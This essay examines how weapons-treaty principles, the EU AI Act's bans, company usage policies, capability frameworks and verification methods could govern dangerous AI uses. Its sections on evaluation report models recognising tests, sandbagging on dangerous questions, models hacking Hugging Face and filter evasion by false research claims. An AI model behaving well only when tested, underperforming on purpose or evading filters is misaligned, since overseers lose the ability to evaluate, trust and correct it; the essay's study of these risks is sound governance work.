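If an army uses an AI model to design a nerve agent for war, it breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) just as it would if its chemists had designed the agent without AI. The breach may occur before anyone makes the agent, since Article I forbids members to "develop" chemical weapons or make military preparations to use them. Perry Robinson points out that OPCW inspectors have no assigned role in monitoring compliance with either prohibition. That job falls to the national authority, which in this case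 would have to investigate its own country's army.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models can give detailed instructions for obtaining pathogens and toxins, simplify laboratory procedures and help identify why an experiment failed. Much of this information is already on the internet, but a beginner can find and understand it faster with a model.

It is less clear how the conventions apply to the company that built the model. A chatbot's answer is neither a toxic chemical nor a pathogen, and a general-purpose model is not equipment designed for a weapon. The CWC also forbids member states to assist anyone in a banned activity, but a company with millions of customers rarely knows which of them intends to poison people. Neither convention covers other dangerous uses of AI, such as an attack on a power grid.

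*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict already provides a suitable standard, because it judges weapons by their effects rather than their physical form. Governments have to review whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful. This review works when an army buys an AI system to attack with, but it helps much less with a chatbot on public sale, because nobody has chosen it as a weapon.

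### An AI version of Article I

A general-purpose criterion for AI, modelled on Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), might read:

> Each member undertakes never to develop, acquire or keep:
>
> 1. AI models, however trained, of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification;
> 2. software or equipment designed to use such models for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

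The word "type" would rule out very few AI models. A vaccine-resistant strain of a disease is hard to justify, but nearly every large AI model has a peaceful use, because the same model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a program and explain how a toxin works. "Type" would still rule out a few specialised models, such as one trained only to design pathogens. Even then, a small adjustment can change a model's type. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed its drug-design model mainly by making it reward toxicity instead of penalising it.

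"Quantity" is more useful, because an inspector can compare somebody's computing power with what the stated purpose requires. The number of copies of a model that can run at once is roughly:

running copies = number of chips ÷ chips needed for each copy

How many copies of a model look suspicious depends on who runs them, just as a suspicious amount of chlorine depends on who holds it. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 10,000 chips could run up to 400 copies. A company with a hundred million customers could easily explain running that many, but a ministry that claimed to be testing its own computers for weaknesses might struggle to explain why it needed 400 copies of a model trained to break into networks. The number of copies could therefore be good evidence of a large hacking or propaganda campaign, but it is poor evidence of work on a biological weapon,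 because one copy is enough to coach a terrorist.

A purpose-based ban raises the question of whose purpose counts. The developer, the company that builds a product on the model and the customer who uses it may have different purposes. Sometimes nobody intends the harm. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were not carrying out a hostile plan by their developer. Some researchers fear a much worse case, loss of control, in which a capable model pursues aims that nobody chose and people can't correct it or switch it off.

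The BWC has the same limitation. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet Union was in breach because its military was making the anthrax for weapons. A vaccine laboratory that accidentally released the same strain would not have broken the treaty. Governments deal with such accidents through biosafety rules, including those on sealed rooms and staff training. An AI criterion would need similar safety rules alongside it.

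The main military powers would probably not accept the words "in armed conflict". The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the BWC existed, whereas armies now use AI for tasks ranging from logistics to choosing targets. Negotiators would be more likely to list forbidden uses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests a list that includes covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear work.

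Under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, a new poison made for war is illegal from the start. If AI rules instead listed forbidden uses, a new abuse would stay legal until somebody added it to the list.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI practices. It took effect on 2 February 2025 and at first named eight, including social scoring, inferring workers' emotions and building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet. A breach does not always require a prohibited purpose. The act's preamble, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, refers to systems with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm.

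Two more bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added them, applies different tests to providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it in either of two cases:

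- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The foreseeability test improves on a pure purpose test because a company can't escape it by showing that it never wanted the images. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Companies may still develop the ability to generate images, and a deployer who produces a banned image by accident is not in breach. The ban on child abuse material also lets authorised testers check whether a system complies, much as the conventions allow some work with poisons for protection.

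A weapons version of this clause could forbid a company from releasing a model that lacked adequate safeguards and would foreseeably help a beginner make a biological weapon, without requiring proof that the company was hostile. The clause would fit loss of control less well. A model might misbehave only once in many thousands of uses, which is foreseeable but hardly "reproducible". It might also misbehave inside the company before any release.

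Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. *Chapter II*, a guide to the act, describes the bans as absolute, so no safeguard or consent can make a forbidden practice lawful. That is no longer quite accurate, because the new rule on intimate images depends on both safeguards and consent.

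National regulators enforce the bans. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first checks for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other fields (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). These authorities can demand documents from companies and fine them, powers that no inspector has over governments under the BWC.

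The European Commission has separate powers over the largest general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit began with 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By October, incidents inside AI laboratories had presented the Commission with what Euronews called the first test of these rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A ban on selling or using a product for a bad purpose does little to address such incidents.

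Article 5 also has large gaps. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which would matter most in a treaty between rival states. It doesn't treat someone who uses AI for a purely personal activity as a deployer, so a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate falls under criminal law instead. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The list of bans has also been slow to grow. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures from photographs of women, appeared in 2019, seven years before the EU explicitly banned such apps.

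### Usage policies

AI companies impose their own purpose-based rules. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models has also banned military uses and activities subject to the American laws that implement the BWC and the CWC.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce such a policy fairly directly. Automated filters block suspicious questions and answers, and staff review flagged accounts and can close them. Cloud companies could also check customers before renting them large numbers of chips. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, like those in banking, under which the provider would verify who the customer is, who owns the business and what it wants the chips for. He notes that a customer refused by one provider could split the work among several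 others.

All these checks depend on what the customer says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who got past filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. A filter cannot reliably distinguish a virologist from a terrorist who writes like one, and a company that blocked both would lose honest customers and slow useful science. Other researchers got past them by asking about lesser-known chemical weapons or using alternative terms. The Novichok agents exposed the same weakness in the chemical schedules.

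Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do little to enforce a usage policy. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that such use was unauthorised, but it could not switch off the copy. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Its policy therefore allowed the American military a use that it forbade to the Chinese army, whereas the BWC and the CWC apply the same prohibitions to all their member states.

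Companies also struggle to hold governments to their policies. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. A treaty that relied on company policies would be weakest where governments wanted the forbidden use.

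### Lists of dangerous capabilities

The nearest AI counterpart of the chemical schedules is the list of abilities that a company looks for in its own models, published in a document called a safety framework. If tests show that a model has a listed ability, or may be close to it, the company has to add safeguards before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further. The table describes three frameworks as they stood in 2025.

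| Developer | Listed capabilities | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making such a weapon |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; hacking; AI self-improvement | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
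| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; signs of deceptive behaviour | Help that makes a mass-casualty attack much more feasible for a group with few resources |

Some triggers have already taken effect. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The closest thing to an official schedule is the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A purpose test would be poorly suited to loss of control, but a list of capabilities can include it because testers can look for warning signs without asking what anyone intended.

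A chemical schedule identifies a molecule, so two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains it. Whether an AI model gives "meaningful help to a novice" is a judgement based on many uncertain test results. An AI developer can also rewrite its own framework, whereas no single chemical company could have removed the Novichok agents from the CWC's schedules once its members had, slowly, added them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, and its framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

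### Tests that age, and models that recognise them

Unlike a molecule's toxicity, a model's abilities can change after an inspector has tested it, because users may give it better tools, let it work for longer or train it further. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements and estimated that most raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Scores from the week of release may therefore be too low a few months later. Test questions can also leak into training data, which makes later scores too high.

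The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes the most advanced models as still difficult to evaluate and suggests that evaluation methods might catch up if an international agreement slowed AI progress. That is plausible, but the reasoning is circular if the agreement itself relies on those evaluations.

Rare behaviour is hard to detect even when a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of its uses, and testers want no more than a probability β of missing it altogether, the number of independent tests they need is:

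n = ln β ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A product used a million times a day would produce the same fault about 100 times daily.

The formula fails if the model can recognise a test. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, testers would need about 300,000 attempts, and if it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript of a test and one of ordinary use, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

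A developer could also cheat on purpose. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple instructions could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering harmless ones normally. Volkswagen did much the same with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Investigators discovered this partly by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor what a model does for customers, which would intrude much further on their privacy.

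### How outsiders might check such claims

Nobody can directly check a promise such as "We will not use AI for hostile purposes." A more specific claim is more promising, such as "This model failed these agreed tests for weapons knowledge, and it is the model our customers use." In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad aims into concrete claims of this kind. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, on 24 November. They discuss three complementary approaches (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification) and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

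Oversight relies on people with access to the company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors read-only access to experiment logs and internal messages, and letting AI agents search them for possible violations. Inspectors could also question staff and examine the hardware. Such access is the best way to learn a project's purpose, since a plan to build a weapon may appear in somebody's emails. But it would expose nearly all the company's secrets, and inspectors might miss a government project kept somewhere else. Relying on the company's word would be worse. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have all used self-reporting, but argues that it can't replace outside oversight.

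Cryptographic proofs allow checks that reveal less private information. Lawfare explains that one country can run agreed code on its private data and show a rival the result, so that the rival can confirm that the right code ran on the right data. A company might first publish a digital fingerprint of its model weights, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file. It would then run the agreed tests and produce a mathematical proof that the scores came from the file with that fingerprint. Outsiders could later check that customers were using the same file. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and adds that developers should keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. A cryptographic proof would not show that the tests were any good or that the model had performed as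 well as it could, and producing one for a very large model is still slow and expensive.

Infrastructure means the chips, networks and power supplies on which models run. Checks on it can reveal an undeclared training run, which a valid proof about a declared model can't do. Governments have made little use of such checks so far. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to verify them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, however, that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

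The three approaches cover different parts of a claim. If a rule required companies to test models before wide release, infrastructure checks could confirm that no large model had gone undeclared, a cryptographic proof could tie the declared model to its score, and inspectors could ask whether the company had prepared the model to fail the test. Even if all three worked, somebody would still have to judge whether the rule was the right one. Baker and colleagues caution that a model may verifiably score below a limit on a risk test without the limit achieving its purpose.

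### A broad ban with a narrow trigger

An AI treaty could follow the CWC in combining a broad prohibition with a much narrower set of triggers for inspection. Members might promise never to use AI to help anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would visit only when a training run passed a compute threshold, a cluster of chips exceeded a certain size, or a test revealed a listed capability. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar structure, although its main prohibition is on building superintelligence, regardless of the builder's intentions.

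Such a treaty would cover methods its drafters had not imagined, and inspectors could leave universities and most companies alone. Officials could revise the triggers as technology changed without renegotiating the prohibition. A developer below every trigger would face fewer inspections but gain no legal protection, so the treaty would avoid the safe harbours that Western delegations feared in the BWC talks. Members could also act on evidence from a whistleblower or a spy. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could make refusing an inspection itself a violation, so the accuser would not have to prove a purpose.

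The main objection to a ban that nobody can verify is that only honest states will comply. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the obvious example. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of breaking the BWC, and Russia has accused the United States. The BWC has no inspectorate to settle these disputes. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She wants an agreement built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

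Negotiators sometimes leave out of a treaty whatever they can't check. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban excluded underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. The superpowers kept testing underground for almost thirty years. An AI treaty that followed this example might limit very large training runs but not what governments did with the finished models.

How much the objection matters depends on how much a government would lose by complying while others cheat. The United States renounced biological weapons because it thought it could manage without them, and no member has ever withdrawn from the BWC. An honest government would likewise give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on using AI to make such weapons, even if its rivals cheated. The ban would also have some effect at home. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that BWC members have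 to put the ban into national law, and police with a warrant can search a company or a terrorist's flat far more easily than a foreign inspector can search a ministry. But a country that gave up military AI or superintelligence while a rival secretly continued might lose its security. The objection seems to me decisive against those prohibitions unless inspectors can also check the chips and training runs.

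Governments may find it easier to begin by reporting accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither would have to admit to a hostile purpose or prove one. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a precedent. Governments agreed to it after the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until instruments in Sweden detected the fallout. An AI accident leaves no fallout, so another country might learn of it only when a model attacked its computers.
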